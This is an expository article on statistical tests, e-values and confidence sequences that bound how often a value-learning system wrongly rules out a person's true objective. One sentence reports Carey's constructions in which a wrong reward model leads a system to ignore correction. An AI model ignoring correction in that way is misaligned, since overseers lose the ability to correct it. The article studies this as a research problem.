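# Controlling the risk of wrongly ruling out correct value hypotheses

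## What it means to rule out a candidate objective

Value learning is an approach to artificial intelligence in which a system starts without a fixed goal and uses evidence, such as a person's choices or answers to questions, to work out what that person wants. The older approach is to write the goal down in advance. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives chess as a case where that works, because a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position covers what the player cares about. In richer settings, there may be infinitely many situations to score, so nobody can list them all.

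Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, gave value learning an early formal definition. Dewey's value learner can learn and then maximize a utility function (a rule that gives better outcomes higher numbers) that nobody wrote into it, as long as its designers give it an idea of what counts as evidence about that function. In the description quoted on LessWrong's *Value Learning* page, the agent holds "a pool of possible utility functions", assigns each a probability based on its history, and rates actions by their expected value over the whole pool. Each member of such a pool is a candidate objective, or value hypothesis. It is a guess at what the person wants, usually a reward function, that is precise enough to predict how the person will choose.

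A system could keep every candidate objective in the pool and only shrink the weights of the poor ones. Something close to elimination tends to happen anyway, because an enormous pool requires a lot of computation and a candidate with a weight of one in a million rarely changes a decision. Dropping candidates explicitly at least lets a designer ask how often the system drops a correct one. Such an error is called a wrong elimination, and the candidates that remain are called the surviving set.

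Ruling out a candidate objective means rejecting a hypothesis in the ordinary statistical sense, and statisticians know a good deal about bounding the chance of false rejections, even across many tests at once. Value learning researchers do not seem to have applied the methods for multiple tests specifically to candidate objectives, so bounds for testing many candidates have to come from general theorems.

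### From an objective to an answer

A guess about what someone wants doesn't predict their actions by itself. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or may want tuna and believe the can contains it. The act fits both objectives, and only a further assumption about Ben's beliefs and mistakes can distinguish them. If Ben is known to hate anchovies, a mistake becomes the more likely explanation.

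The assumed link from an objective to the probabilities of a person's answers or actions is the response model. For choices between two options the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, also known as logistic choice. If a candidate objective gives options A and B the rewards r(A) and r(B), the person picks A with probability

exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)])).

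When two options have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. The better option is chosen 80% of the time when the gap in reward is ln 4 (about 1.39), and about 95% of the time when the gap is 3. The model therefore allows for mistakes, which are most likely when the rewards are close.

The formula uses only the gap between rewards, so comparisons can identify only differences in reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Adding 10 to every reward changes no predictions, so the original and shifted reward functions count as one candidate when ruling candidates out. Some versions of the model multiply the gap by a rationality parameter β, which is larger for people whose choices track the reward more closely. This creates another ambiguity, because doubling β while halving every reward also changes no predictions.

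### One hundred candidates

Suppose an assistant has 100 candidate objectives for one person, exactly one of which is correct. It repeatedly asks the person to choose between two options, and each candidate predicts a choice for every question. The person makes the choice predicted by the correct candidate with probability 0.8, independently each time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this means the two options always differ in reward by ln 4.

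The likelihood ratio between the correct candidate and one of the 99 wrong ones is the probability of the observed answers under the correct candidate divided by their probability under the wrong one. A question on which both candidates predict the same answer leaves the ratio unchanged. When their predictions differ, the answer predicted by the correct candidate has probability 0.8 under that candidate and 0.2 under the wrong one, so it multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the person slips and gives the other answer, the ratio is multiplied by 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. After ten such questions, with eight expected replies and two slips, the ratio is 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1.

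Early on, the wrong candidate can be ahead by chance. After three questions on which the two candidates disagree, there is about a 10% chance that the person has made at least two mistakes, which is enough to put the wrong candidate ahead.

The average growth in the logarithm of this ratio per question is the information per question, or Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is 0.8 × ln 4 − 0.2 × ln 4 = 0.6 × ln 4, or about 0.83, on each question where the candidates disagree, and zero on the rest. If the person followed the correct candidate only 60% of the time, it would fall to 0.2 × ln 1.5, or about 0.08, and the assistant would need roughly ten times as many questions to get the same evidence on average. Liu and colleagues show that a comparison also adds little information about a reward model when its outcome is nearly certain in advance.

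The crudest way to rule out candidates is to drop any that an answer contradicts. This never eliminates the correct candidate if every answer is error-free. But if a person answers wrongly one time in five, the probability that the correct candidate survives 20 questions is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, study this kind of elimination for robot rewards. They prove that it never removes the true reward if that reward is in the starting set and every answer is true, but that a single false answer removes it permanently. To prevent this, they group answers into batches and keep any candidate that fits enough of each batch, given an assumed cap on the share of false answers. In a simulated walking task with 20% false answers, performance dropped significantly with the cap set at zero, while a cap of 30% did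 little harm, though they expect higher caps to require more questions in general.

The guarantee depends on the cap. In the hundred-candidate example, the slips are random, and a batch of ten contains more than two of them 32% of the time. A cap of 20%, the true average rate, would therefore rule out the correct candidate in about a third of first batches. The assistant needs a rule that accounts for the probability of a batch with more slips than average.

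### Which mistake the test bounds

A statistical test has a null hypothesis, which is the claim it may reject, and a level, α, which is the largest probability of rejecting that claim when it is true. The level does not limit the probability of the opposite mistake, failing to reject a false null. That probability depends on how much data there is and how far the truth is from the null. The test's designer should therefore choose the null so that wrongly rejecting it is the worse mistake.

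In value learning, the error to control is ruling out the correct objective. The null hypothesis for each candidate must therefore be that the candidate is correct, meaning that the person's answers follow the probabilities that the candidate and the response model together imply. Rejecting a true null then means ruling out the correct candidate, and the significance level α bounds the probability of doing so. This bound holds whichever candidate is correct and requires no prior probabilities.

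One test of this kind for the hundred candidates is to ask 20 questions and drop every candidate that the answers contradict eight or more times. On average, the answers contradict the correct candidate four times, and the binomial distribution puts the chance of eight or more contradictions at 3.2%. If a wrong candidate disagrees with the correct one on half the questions, the answers contradict it ten times on average, and the test drops it 92% of the time. The 3.2% figure holds only if the assistant fixes the number of questions beforehand and checks the count once. Checking after every answer creates more chances to drop the correct candidate, so it requires a tool such as the e-value, a measure of evidence that can stay valid under repeated checks.

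The usual null hypothesis in applied statistics is "no effect", so an analyst who wants to know what people value might test, for each feature, the null "this feature does not matter". The significance level of that test limits how often the analyst credits people with a value they do not hold, but not how often the analyst overlooks one they do hold. Overlooking a value is the dangerous mistake if the analyst then deletes every feature that failed to reach significance.

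Suppose a feature matters modestly, so people choose the option that has it 60% of the time. With 20 choices, a one-sided test at the 5% level rejects "does not matter" only if at least 15 favour the feature. That happens just 13% of the time, so an analyst who rules out the feature whenever the test fails to reject will wrongly rule it out 87% of the time, even though the test is working as designed.

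If the null hypothesis is instead that the feature matters at least this much, the analyst can delete the feature at the 5% level only when seven or fewer of the 20 choices favour it. This test wrongly deletes the real value in 2 cases out of 100, but it also keeps a feature nobody cares about in 87 cases out of 100. Both tests have equally little data, but this one keeps the feature when the evidence is inconclusive, whereas the original test deletes it.

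In a drug trial, finding no significant difference between two treatments does not show that they are equivalent. To conclude equivalence, the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) requires the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference to lie inside a margin on either side of zero, which holds the probability of falsely concluding equivalence at 2.5%. An analyst who wants to delete a feature is making a similar claim and should meet the same standard.

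It is still reasonable to ask which features matter. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) extracts interpretable features from preference data, and part of its method describes which preferences a dataset can measure. That is useful to know before deleting anything, because if the options people compared rarely differed in honesty, for example, their choices will show no effect of honesty however much they care about it.

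### The assumption underneath

All these probabilities depend on realizability, the assumption that the pool contains a correct candidate and that the response model is right. If the pool contains no correct candidate, the bound on wrong elimination holds trivially because there is no correct candidate to eliminate, but every remaining candidate is wrong.

An error in the response model can make the test drop the correct candidate far more often than the assistant expects. Suppose the assistant believes that the person is right 80% of the time, but the true figure is 60%. The 20-question test then drops the correct candidate with probability 58%, while the assistant calculates 3.2%. The European Medicines Agency warns of a similar problem in trials. Poor sensitivity makes two treatments look more alike than they are, which raises the risk of falsely declaring equivalence but not superiority.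 Choosing the right null hypothesis therefore doesn't remove the risk from careless data. A system that keeps probabilities and never eliminates a candidate is also at risk. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructs cases where a wrong reward model or prior keeps a system's beliefs from converging on the true objective and leads it to ignore correction.

### What each mistake costs

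A system that keeps too many wrong candidates and tries to respect them all will hold back from actions that any of them rates as terrible, or stop to ask. Van Roy retells the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and suggests that a genie aware of its own uncertainty could have asked, "are you really sure? even food?" A genie that had ruled out the hypothesis "gold, but not food" would have had no reason to ask.

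Dropping the correct candidate misdirects everything the system does afterwards. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a system whose objective includes only some of them. Limited resources force trade-offs among the attributes. They give conditions under which optimizing the incomplete objective indefinitely lowers the person's utility without limit. In their example, a recommender system optimizes advertising revenue and quality of engagement, while its designers also care about diversity of content and community well-being. The designers' utility rises at first, then falls as the system diverts resources from the omitted attributes.

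Ruling out the correct candidate often does little harm if a similar one survives, but similar reward functions can lead to very different behaviour. Van Roy describes a three-state world in which a large reward lies beyond an unpleasant intermediate state. If a reward function gives the intermediate state even a small bonus for leading to the large reward, staying there for ever can become optimal, although it is the worst available policy under the true rewards.

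Wrongly ruling out a correct candidate is also harder to fix with later evidence than keeping a wrong one. More answers can still remove a wrong candidate, but a correct one that has been ruled out cannot return, at least in schemes like that of Xie and colleagues, where the set of surviving candidates can only shrink. Acting too early makes this worse. *What is ambitious value learning?* (Shah, 2018) lists choosing actions before the learned utility function has converged among the practical problems that one can ignore only by assuming unlimited data and computing power.

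A more cautious rule is also more likely to keep wrong candidates. At the extreme, a rule that never drops anything makes no wrong eliminations, but it also never narrows the set of candidates. In the 20-question test, requiring ten contradictions instead of eight cuts the chance of losing the correct candidate from 3.2% to about 0.3%, but the chance of keeping the wrong candidate described above rises from 8% to 39%.

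## Testing one candidate after every answer: e-values and confidence sequences

Checking after every answer would let the assistant drop a poor candidate early and ask the person fewer questions, but it raises the error rate of an ordinary test such as the 20-question one.

Suppose the person still slips one time in five, and after each answer the assistant applies a one-sided binomial test at the 5% level to the correct candidate. The test rejects the candidate if the answers have contradicted it so often that a correct candidate would fare as badly at most 5% of the time. That takes two contradictions after 2 questions, three after 3 or 4, and four after 5, 6 or 7. The chance that the test has rejected the correct candidate at some point builds up like this:

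- By question 2, a rejection requires two slips in a row, which have probability 0.2² = 4.0%.
- Question 4 adds the two sequences in which one of the first two answers is right and the other three are slips. Their probability is 2 × 0.2³ × 0.8 = 1.28%, which brings the total to 5.3%.
- Question 6 adds 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8² = 0.51%, for the five ways to place two slips among the first four answers without an earlier rejection and then slip twice more.
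- Question 7 adds 14 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8³ = 1.15%, for the 14 ways to reach three slips in six answers without an earlier rejection and then slip again. The total is now 6.9%.

Questions 3 and 5 add nothing, because any sequence that fails there has already failed at an earlier question. By question 20, the chance of having rejected the correct candidate is 11.1%. With no limit on the number of questions, the test is certain to reject it eventually. The test's threshold stays about 1.64 standard deviations above the expected number of contradictions. But the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about random sums, implies that the actual number will at some point exceed the expected number by more than any fixed multiple of the standard deviation.

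Statisticians have long warned about this. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace the warnings to 1940, when Feller noticed the practice in research on extrasensory perception. Anscombe later called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion". Yet in an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

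### Evidence as winnings from a bet

An e-value for a hypothesis is a nonnegative number calculated from the data, with an expected value of at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) explains it as the payout of a one-dollar bet against the hypothesis.

Suppose a candidate and one rival disagree on a question. A ticket costs $1 and pays $4 if the person gives the rival's answer, or 25 cents otherwise. If the candidate is correct, the person gives the rival's answer with probability 0.2, so the average payout is 0.2 × $4 + 0.8 × $0.25 = $1. The bet is then fair, and a large payout is evidence against the candidate. The payout per dollar staked is an e-value, a nonnegative quantity that averages at most 1 if the candidate is correct. By Markov's inequality, such a quantity reaches 1/α with probability at most α, so an e-value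 of 20 or more justifies rejecting the candidate at the 5% level.

That is enough for a single look at the data, but for repeated looks the assistant needs an e-process, a running e-value whose expected value is at most 1 no matter when the assistant stops. The decision to stop may depend on all the answers so far, but not on future ones.

Chugg and colleagues warn that a sequence of e-values is not automatically an e-process. Ramdas and Wang's *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (2025) describes how to turn any test at the 5% level into an e-value that pays $20 when the test rejects and nothing otherwise. If the binomial test is converted this way and the candidate is correct, the average payout is at most $1 at any question number fixed in advance. But an assistant that stops at the first rejection, or at question 20 if there has been none, collects $20 with probability 11.1%. Its average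 payout is therefore $2.22, which exceeds the $1 limit that an e-process must satisfy under any stopping rule.

Suppose a bettor starts with $1 and stakes all their current capital on each new ticket. Their capital is then the product of the payouts per dollar staked so far, and it is an e-process as long as each ticket is fair given everything that came before it.

### Ville's inequality

By Ville's inequality, if the hypothesis is true, the probability that an e-process ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The proof is short for the running product.

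1. Let M be the bettor's capital. It starts at 1 and never falls below 0, and if the hypothesis is true, the expected gain from each bet is at most zero.
2. Pick any number of questions n. Have the bettor quit the first time M reaches 1/α, or at question n if that has not happened.
3. Quitting early cannot turn a fair game into a profitable one, because every round the bettor skips had an expected gain of at most zero or better for the house. The expected final capital is therefore at most 1.
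4. The final capital is at least 1/α whenever M reached 1/α, and at least 0 otherwise. Its expected value is therefore at least 1/α times the probability that M reached 1/α by question n. Since that expected value is at most 1, the probability is at most α.
5. This holds for every n, so it also holds with no limit on the number of questions.

The proof depends on the capital never going negative. The bettor starts with one dollar and cannot borrow. A gambler with unlimited credit could double the stake after each loss and be almost sure of coming out ahead eventually.

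### A fixed rival

The tickets in the example come from a general recipe. Let p be the probabilities that the tested candidate gives to the possible answers, and q the probabilities that a fixed rival gives to them. The bet pays q/p for the answer that the person gives, which is the likelihood ratio of the rival to the candidate. (The earlier ratio of 4,096 to 1 was the other way up, with the correct candidate on top.) If the candidate is correct, the expected payout is

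Σ p(y) × q(y)/p(y) = Σ q(y) = 1,

where the sum runs over the possible answers y. The same argument applies to each new answer given the earlier ones, so the likelihood ratio of any fixed rival to the correct candidate is an e-process. The rival itself doesn't have to be right.

On every question where the two disagree, a slip multiplies the ratio by 4 and a correct answer divides it by 4. The ratio is therefore 4ᵏ when slips outnumber correct answers by k, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 4ᵏ is at most 4⁻ᵏ. A rule that drops a candidate when the ratio reaches 20 needs slips to outnumber correct answers by three, because 4² is 16 and 4³ is 64. It drops the correct candidate with probability at most 1/64, or about 1.6%.

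The table shows the chance that each rule has dropped the correct candidate, assuming the rival disagrees with that candidate on every question.

| Questions asked | Binomial test, checked once at that point | Binomial test, checked after every answer | Likelihood ratio of 20, checked after every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| 4 | 2.7% | 5.3% | 0.8% |
| 7 | 3.3% | 6.9% | 1.4% |
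| 20 | 3.2% | 11.1% | 1.6% |
| No limit | – | 100% | 1.6% |

The likelihood ratio rule's error rate is below the 5% limit because the ratio jumps from 16 to 64 without stopping at 20. Ramdas and colleagues say this kind of overshoot is the main reason Ville's inequality is loose, though they consider the effect minor in practice. The overshoot is fairly large here because each answer changes the ratio so much. At a threshold of 64 the bound is exact, since the chance that the slips ever lead by three in an endless series of such questions is exactly 1/64.

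If the rival is correct, each question raises the logarithm of the likelihood ratio by about 0.83 on average, which is the information per question. No other bet against the candidate then has a higher expected logarithmic growth, so the likelihood ratio is the standard choice. The growth rate determines how many questions it takes to eliminate the candidate.

A careless bet can leave the test valid but unable to rule out the candidate. If the rival assigns zero probability to an answer and the person gives that answer, the capital drops to zero and stays there, so later evidence against the candidate cannot count. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm". The Bradley–Terry model avoids it because every answer has nonzero probability under every candidate.

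### From tests to a surviving set

The assistant can give every candidate in the pool its own e-process and keep the candidates whose e-process has not reached 1/α. This is called inverting the tests, and it produces a series of sets called a confidence sequence. With probability at least 1 − α, every set in the sequence contains the correct candidate. The guarantee of an ordinary 95% confidence set holds only for a sample size chosen in advance.

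Only the correct candidate can be wrongly eliminated, so the error rate depends only on that candidate's e-process. The test therefore needs no correction for the size of the pool, provided that each candidate has a single e-process. A candidate tested separately against each of 99 others would have 99 chances to be eliminated. The assistant must also fix α before it sees the answers.

The assistant can make each elimination permanent, or it can readmit a candidate when its e-process falls below 1/α again. Both rules have the same guarantee, because if one ever excludes the correct candidate, so does the other. Permanent elimination gives smaller sets, but readmission can correct a mistake. In the example, an unlucky run of slips may put the rival three questions ahead, but the correct candidate then makes up an average of 0.6 questions each time the assistant asks another that separates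 the two. If the assistant keeps asking such questions, the correct candidate soon returns.

A candidate's survival is weak evidence in its favour. Chugg and colleagues point out that a bet that always pays $1 is a valid e-value, yet it never rejects even a badly wrong hypothesis. A candidate can also survive because its rival was badly chosen or because no question has distinguished the two.

### From Ville to universal inference

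Jean Ville published his inequality in 1939, in a thesis on flaws in Richard von Mises's theory of probability, and called it the theorem of gamblers' ruin. Abraham Wald built sequential tests on likelihood ratios in the 1940s, but with a stopping rule specified in advance. Herbert Robbins's work, some of it with Donald Darling, is the closest of the three to what a value learner needs. He and Darling introduced confidence sequences in 1967, and by 1970 Robbins was constructing them from likelihood ratios and Ville's inequality.

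For decades afterward, few statisticians worked on the idea. According to Ramdas and Wang, interest revived between 2018 and 2020, when several groups independently posted closely related work under different names. Much of it appeared in 2019, including papers on expressing evidence in terms of bets, on tests that allow optional stopping, and on how to combine e-values. In 2020, five of the researchers agreed on the name "e-value".

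One development from that period deals with how to choose the rival. A learner rarely knows in advance which rival to bet on, but picking the candidate that best fits the answers after seeing them makes the test invalid. Suppose two candidates disagree on a single question. If the person slips, the rival fits best and the ratio is 4. Otherwise the correct candidate fits best and the ratio is 1. The average ratio is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6, but an e-value's average can be at most 1.

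Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2020) solve this in *Universal Inference* by splitting the data. They use one half to choose the rival by any method, and compute the likelihood ratio on the other half. The rival is fixed given the first half, so the ratio is an e-value. Their sequential version doesn't require setting data aside, because the rival for each new answer is the best estimate from the answers before it.

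The method is called "universal" because it works at any sample size and needs none of the usual regularity conditions. The classical likelihood ratio test relies on a large-sample approximation that requires, among other things, that different parameters predict different data. A reward model with an unknown rationality parameter β violates this condition, because multiplying the rewards by a constant and dividing β by the same constant leaves the predictions unchanged. The universal method is still valid for such a model, but it cannot distinguish candidates that predict the same answers.

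It also works for a candidate that doesn't specify part of the response model, such as the person's slip rate. The assistant plays a separate game against each possible slip rate and counts only the smallest winnings. In practice, it divides by the candidate's highest likelihood under any allowed slip rate. The assistant rules out the candidate only if it does badly under every allowed slip rate.

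This generality makes the confidence sets larger and the tests less sensitive. For the mean of a normal distribution in many dimensions, Wasserman and colleagues calculate that the squared radius of their split-data confidence set is about four times that of the classical set. They also ran a simulation with 200 observations, testing at the 10% level whether data came from one normal distribution or a mixture of two. Their test almost never rejected wrongly, but it detected real mixtures less often than a bootstrap test, which estimates its threshold by resampling. The bootstrap test also controlled its errors in the simulation, but there is no proof that it always will.

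### Betting on an average of the candidates

A learner can also predict each answer with a weighted average of all the candidates' predictions, as in *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (Kirschner, Krause and colleagues, 2025). The evidence against a candidate is the product of the probabilities that these averages assigned to the actual answers, divided by the product of the probabilities that the candidate assigned to them. The learner can change the weights after every answer, and the test is valid as long as the weights depend only on earlier answers. Putting all the weight on one estimate gives the running version of universal inference.

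If the weights follow Bayes' rule, the test is to drop a candidate when its posterior probability falls below α times its prior probability. With 100 equally likely candidates and α = 5%, each starts at 1%, and the learner drops any that falls below 0.05%. A value learner of Dewey's kind already keeps these probabilities, so it could apply this rule with no further calculation.

The guarantee holds even if the prior is inaccurate, though a poor prior makes the surviving sets larger. If the correct candidate is in the pool with a prior above zero, however small, it has at least a 95% chance of never being removed. By contrast, a rule that drops every candidate with a probability below 0.05% would remove a correct candidate with a prior of 0.01% before the person had answered anything. Kirschner and colleagues note that the learner's own probability that the set contains the correct candidate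 will typically differ from 95%.

Exact Bayesian updating takes too much computation for most large models. Because the learner is free to choose the weights, it can use a rough sample from the posterior and still have a valid test. It can also replace the average likelihood with a lower bound from variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior. Cruder approximations give larger sets but do not raise the chance of wrong elimination above α.

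Kirschner and colleagues also derive explicit formulas for some common models. For linear regression, which would suit ratings on a numerical scale, their bound improves on an influential 2011 result by up to a factor of two. It also doesn't require knowing in advance how large the true weights could be.

The formula for logistic regression applies directly to choices between two options. If a reward function is a weighted sum of d features, the Bradley–Terry model is a logistic regression on the difference in features between the options. After t answers, the surviving set contains every reward function whose log likelihood is within

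ln(1/α) + 10d × ln(e + St/(2d))

of the best fit, where S is a limit on the length of the vector of weights. With five features, S = 5, α = 5% and 100 answers, this allowance is about 201. A reward function that is indifferent between all options gives every answer a probability of one half, so it can be at most 100 × ln 2, or about 69, behind the best fit. The formula cannot rule out even complete indifference until the person has answered nearly 400 questions. It has to allow for the worst possible sequence of answers, so a learner with few answers should compute the test from its actual predictions instead.

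### When the learner picks its own questions

A good learner chooses questions that separate the candidates it still has, so its later questions depend on the earlier answers. Many standard methods assume independent data and do not cover this. The betting argument does. Once the assistant has chosen a question x, the correct candidate gives the true probability p(y | x) of each answer y, and the expected payout is

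Σ p(y | x) × q(y | x)/p(y | x) = Σ q(y | x) = 1.

This is true for every possible question, so it doesn't matter how the assistant chose x, provided it chose before hearing the answer. Each bet is still fair if the assistant picks the most informative question or decides when to stop based on the results so far.

The person's answer must still follow the response model, though, whatever questions and answers came before it. If earlier questions tire or influence people, the response model has to include that history. The record must also include every answer, except answers to questions the assistant decided to ignore before hearing the reply. If the assistant discards answers because it dislikes them, no method can recover the guarantee.

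A complete record of the answers is enough to compute an e-value, even if nobody knows why the questioning stopped. Ramdas and Wang give an example with eight observations, which could be a person's choices between the same two kinds of option. All but the third favour the first kind. The p-value for the hypothesis that the person is indifferent is 3.5% if the questioner planned to ask eight questions, but 7.8% if the plan was to stop after five choices in a row for the same kind. Under either plan, the likelihood ratio of a rival hypothesis that predicts the first kind 80% of the time to the hypothesis of indifference is 0.8⁷ × 0.2/0.5⁸, or about 10.7. This is below the threshold of 20, so the assistant would keep the hypothesis of indifference and could ask more questions.

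Emmenegger, Mutný and Krause (2023), in *Likelihood Ratio Confidence Sets for Sequential Decision Making*, prove the guarantee for questions chosen in this way and test it in simulations. Their method follows the running version of universal inference, except that it raises each likelihood ratio to a power between 0 and 1, using a lower power where the estimate is probably bad. Early estimates are often poor, and betting heavily on them makes the surviving set too large, especially when there is little noise. The test remains valid with these powers. With a power of one half, for example, the ticket from before pays $2 or 50 cents, and its average payout is 80 cents.

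The simulations are bandit problems, in which an algorithm repeatedly picks an option and receives a noisy payoff, aiming to maximise the total. It picks the option that looks best under the most favourable payoff function still in the surviving set. Emmenegger and colleagues ran it on survival times, on counts and with two kinds of additive noise, repeating each experiment 10 times. In the median run, the algorithm lost less payoff with their sets than with any other method that has a proven guarantee, and did about as well as with hand-tuned sets that have no such guarantee.

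They also checked how often the sets kept the true function after 15 rounds, across 200 runs. The likelihood-ratio sets kept it more often than the stated level required, while the hand-tuned sets lost it too often. Some excess caution is expected, because the guarantee covers every round and they checked only one. Other sets with proven guarantees were much more cautious than the likelihood-ratio sets. In all these experiments, however, the algorithm was given the type of noise, whereas an assistant learning from a person has to assume a response model.

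## Many candidates at once: familywise error control

If an analyst tests 100 true hypotheses at the 5% level and the tests are independent, the chance of rejecting at least one of them is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Statisticians call the probability of rejecting at least one true hypothesis the familywise error rate (FWER). A procedure controls the FWER in the strong sense if it keeps the FWER at or below α no matter which hypotheses are true.

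The simplest such procedure, the Bonferroni correction, tests each of m hypotheses at level α/m. The union bound states that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their probabilities. So even if all m hypotheses are true, the probability of rejecting at least one of them is at most m × α/m = α.

The correction makes wrong candidates much harder to rule out. With 100 candidates, each test has a level of 0.05%, so the 20-question test would require 12 contradictions instead of eight to drop a candidate. If a wrong candidate disagrees with the correct one on half the questions, the chance of dropping it would fall from 92% to 20%.

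Holm's 1979 procedure recovers part of this loss. It first tests the hypothesis with the strongest evidence against it, at level α/m. After each rejection, it divides α by the number of hypotheses that remain. Suppose m₀ of the hypotheses are true. When the procedure first rejects a true one, all m₀ are still on the list, so the level at that step is at most α/m₀. By the union bound over the m₀ true hypotheses, the probability of rejecting any of them is at most α. *The Sequential Rejection Principle of Familywise Error Control* (Goeman and Solari, 2010) describes Shaffer's 1986 refinement, which divides α by the largest number of remaining hypotheses that could be true together. If the hypotheses all contradict one another, that number is one from the start.

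Closed testing, which Marcus, Peritz and Gabriel introduced in 1976, is more general. The analyst also tests combinations of hypotheses, such as "A, B and D are all true", each at level α, and rejects a single hypothesis only after rejecting every combination that contains it. To reject any true hypothesis, the analyst must first reject the combination made up of exactly the true ones, which happens with probability at most α. Ten hypotheses can require 1,023 tests. But if only one candidate objective can be correct, no combination of two or more can be true, so the analyst needs only the single tests, each at the full level α.

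### One correct candidate, no correction

Stefansson, Kim and Hsu introduced the partitioning principle in 1988, and Finner and Strassburger generalized it in 2002. The analyst divides the possibilities into cases that cannot overlap and tests each case at level α. *Simultaneous confidence sets for ranks using the partitioning principle* (Al Mohamad, van Zwet and colleagues, 2017) explains that at most one case is true, so the probability of rejecting a true case is at most α without any adjustment for multiple tests.

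A pool with exactly one correct candidate already has this form, so the confidence sequences described earlier need no correction for the pool's size. However, the number of wrong candidates that survive grows with the pool. A test that keeps 8% of wrong candidates leaves about eight in a pool of a hundred and about 80,000 in a pool of a million.

The assistant can also reject claims about groups of candidates at no extra risk. Suppose 40 of the 100 candidates put some weight on privacy. The claim "this person values privacy" is true if the correct candidate is one of the 40, so the assistant should reject the claim only after eliminating all 40. The rejection is then wrong only if the assistant has eliminated the correct candidate. The same goes for claims about honesty, speed or anything else the candidates specify. With probability at least 95%, all these rejections are correct, so an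 analyst who wants to delete unimportant features can check as many as they like.

*Principles in Harmony* (Brannath and Kluge, 2026) describes a general equivalence between procedures that control the FWER and confidence sets for which hypotheses are true and which are false. It also cites Finner and Strassburger's proof that partitioning is never less efficient than closed testing and is sometimes more efficient. A closed test must limit errors whenever a given combination of hypotheses is true, even if others are true as well, while a partitioning test must limit them only when all the others are false.

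### Where the union bound goes

Research on best-arm identification seems to contradict this. In that problem, an algorithm samples K options, called arms, with unknown average payoffs, and must name the best one with error probability at most δ. Only one statement of the form "arm i is best" can be true, yet the proofs often divide δ by K − 1. In *Where Does the Union Bound Go?*, de Heide (2026) resolves the puzzle by asking which null hypotheses the algorithm is testing.

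Suppose the null for arm i is that it is not the best. Naming an arm as the best then means rejecting its null. With K arms, K − 1 of these nulls are true, so the union bound has K − 1 terms. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, study a similar problem, choosing the settings of a trained AI model. Their null for each setting is that it is unreliable, and many of these nulls can be true at once.

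If the null hypothesis for each arm is instead that the arm is the best, only one null is true, and an algorithm that eliminates arms needs no correction across them. But an arm is best only if it beats each of the K − 1 others, so an algorithm that drops an arm as soon as any competitor looks better has K − 1 chances to wrongly drop the best one. The union bound then applies to the K − 1 comparisons within the test of that arm.

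What De Heide describes for arms can also happen to candidate objectives. Suppose the assistant places 99 separate bets against each candidate, one on each rival, and drops the candidate if any of the 99 likelihood ratios reaches 20. For the correct candidate, each ratio reaches 20 with probability at most 1/64, because the rival has to lead by three answers. The total chance of dropping the correct candidate depends on how similar the rivals are. If they all make the same predictions on the questions asked, their ratios rise and fall together, and the total chance stays at 1/64, or 1.6%. If each question separates the correct candidate from just one rival, the comparisons are independent, and with no limit on the number of questions, the assistant drops the correct candidate with probability 1 − (63/64)⁹⁹, or 79%.

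A Bonferroni correction covers both cases. It gives each comparison a level of 0.05/99, which raises the threshold from 20 to 1,980. A rival now has to lead by six answers instead of three, because 4⁵ is 1,024 and 4⁶ is 4,096. The chance of eliminating the correct candidate is at most 99/4,096, or 2.4%. A correct rival gains an average of 0.6 answers per separating question, so eliminating a wrong candidate now takes an average of 10 such questions instead of 5.

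### One bet on the average

The assistant can avoid the correction and keep the threshold at 20 by placing a single bet against each candidate, using the average of the 99 likelihood ratios as its e-process. *E-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2019) shows that the average of any e-values for the same hypothesis is itself an e-value, however strongly they depend on one another. This is because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, and none of these exceeds 1.

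Averaging dilutes the evidence. Suppose one rival is far ahead of the candidate and the other 98 have ratios near zero. The average is then about 1/99 of the leading ratio, so the leading ratio must reach about 1,980 before the average reaches 20. This requires a lead of six answers, the same as under the Bonferroni correction.

Averaging does help when several rivals do well. *Confidence and discoveries with e-values* (2019), a companion paper to *E-values*, gives the Bonferroni rule for n e-values as the largest one divided by n, which never exceeds their average. If ten rivals make the same successful predictions, each needs a ratio of only 198, or a lead of four answers. If all 99 rivals do, a lead of three is enough. The Bonferroni rule requires a lead of six in both cases.

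The remaining cost grows with the logarithm of the pool size. To eliminate a wrong candidate from a pool of m, the correct candidate's likelihood ratio against it must reach about (m − 1)/α, which takes roughly

[ln(1/α) + ln(m − 1)] / (information per question)

questions. With α = 5%, m = 100 and 0.83 units of information per separating question, this gives (3.0 + 4.6)/0.83, or about nine. The exact average is ten because the ratio overshoots the threshold. A million candidates would require a lead of 13 answers, or about 22 separating questions on average. The pool is 10,000 times as large, but the number of questions only a little more than doubles.

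With 100 equally likely candidates, the Bayesian rule from the previous section also requires a single successful rival to lead by six answers.

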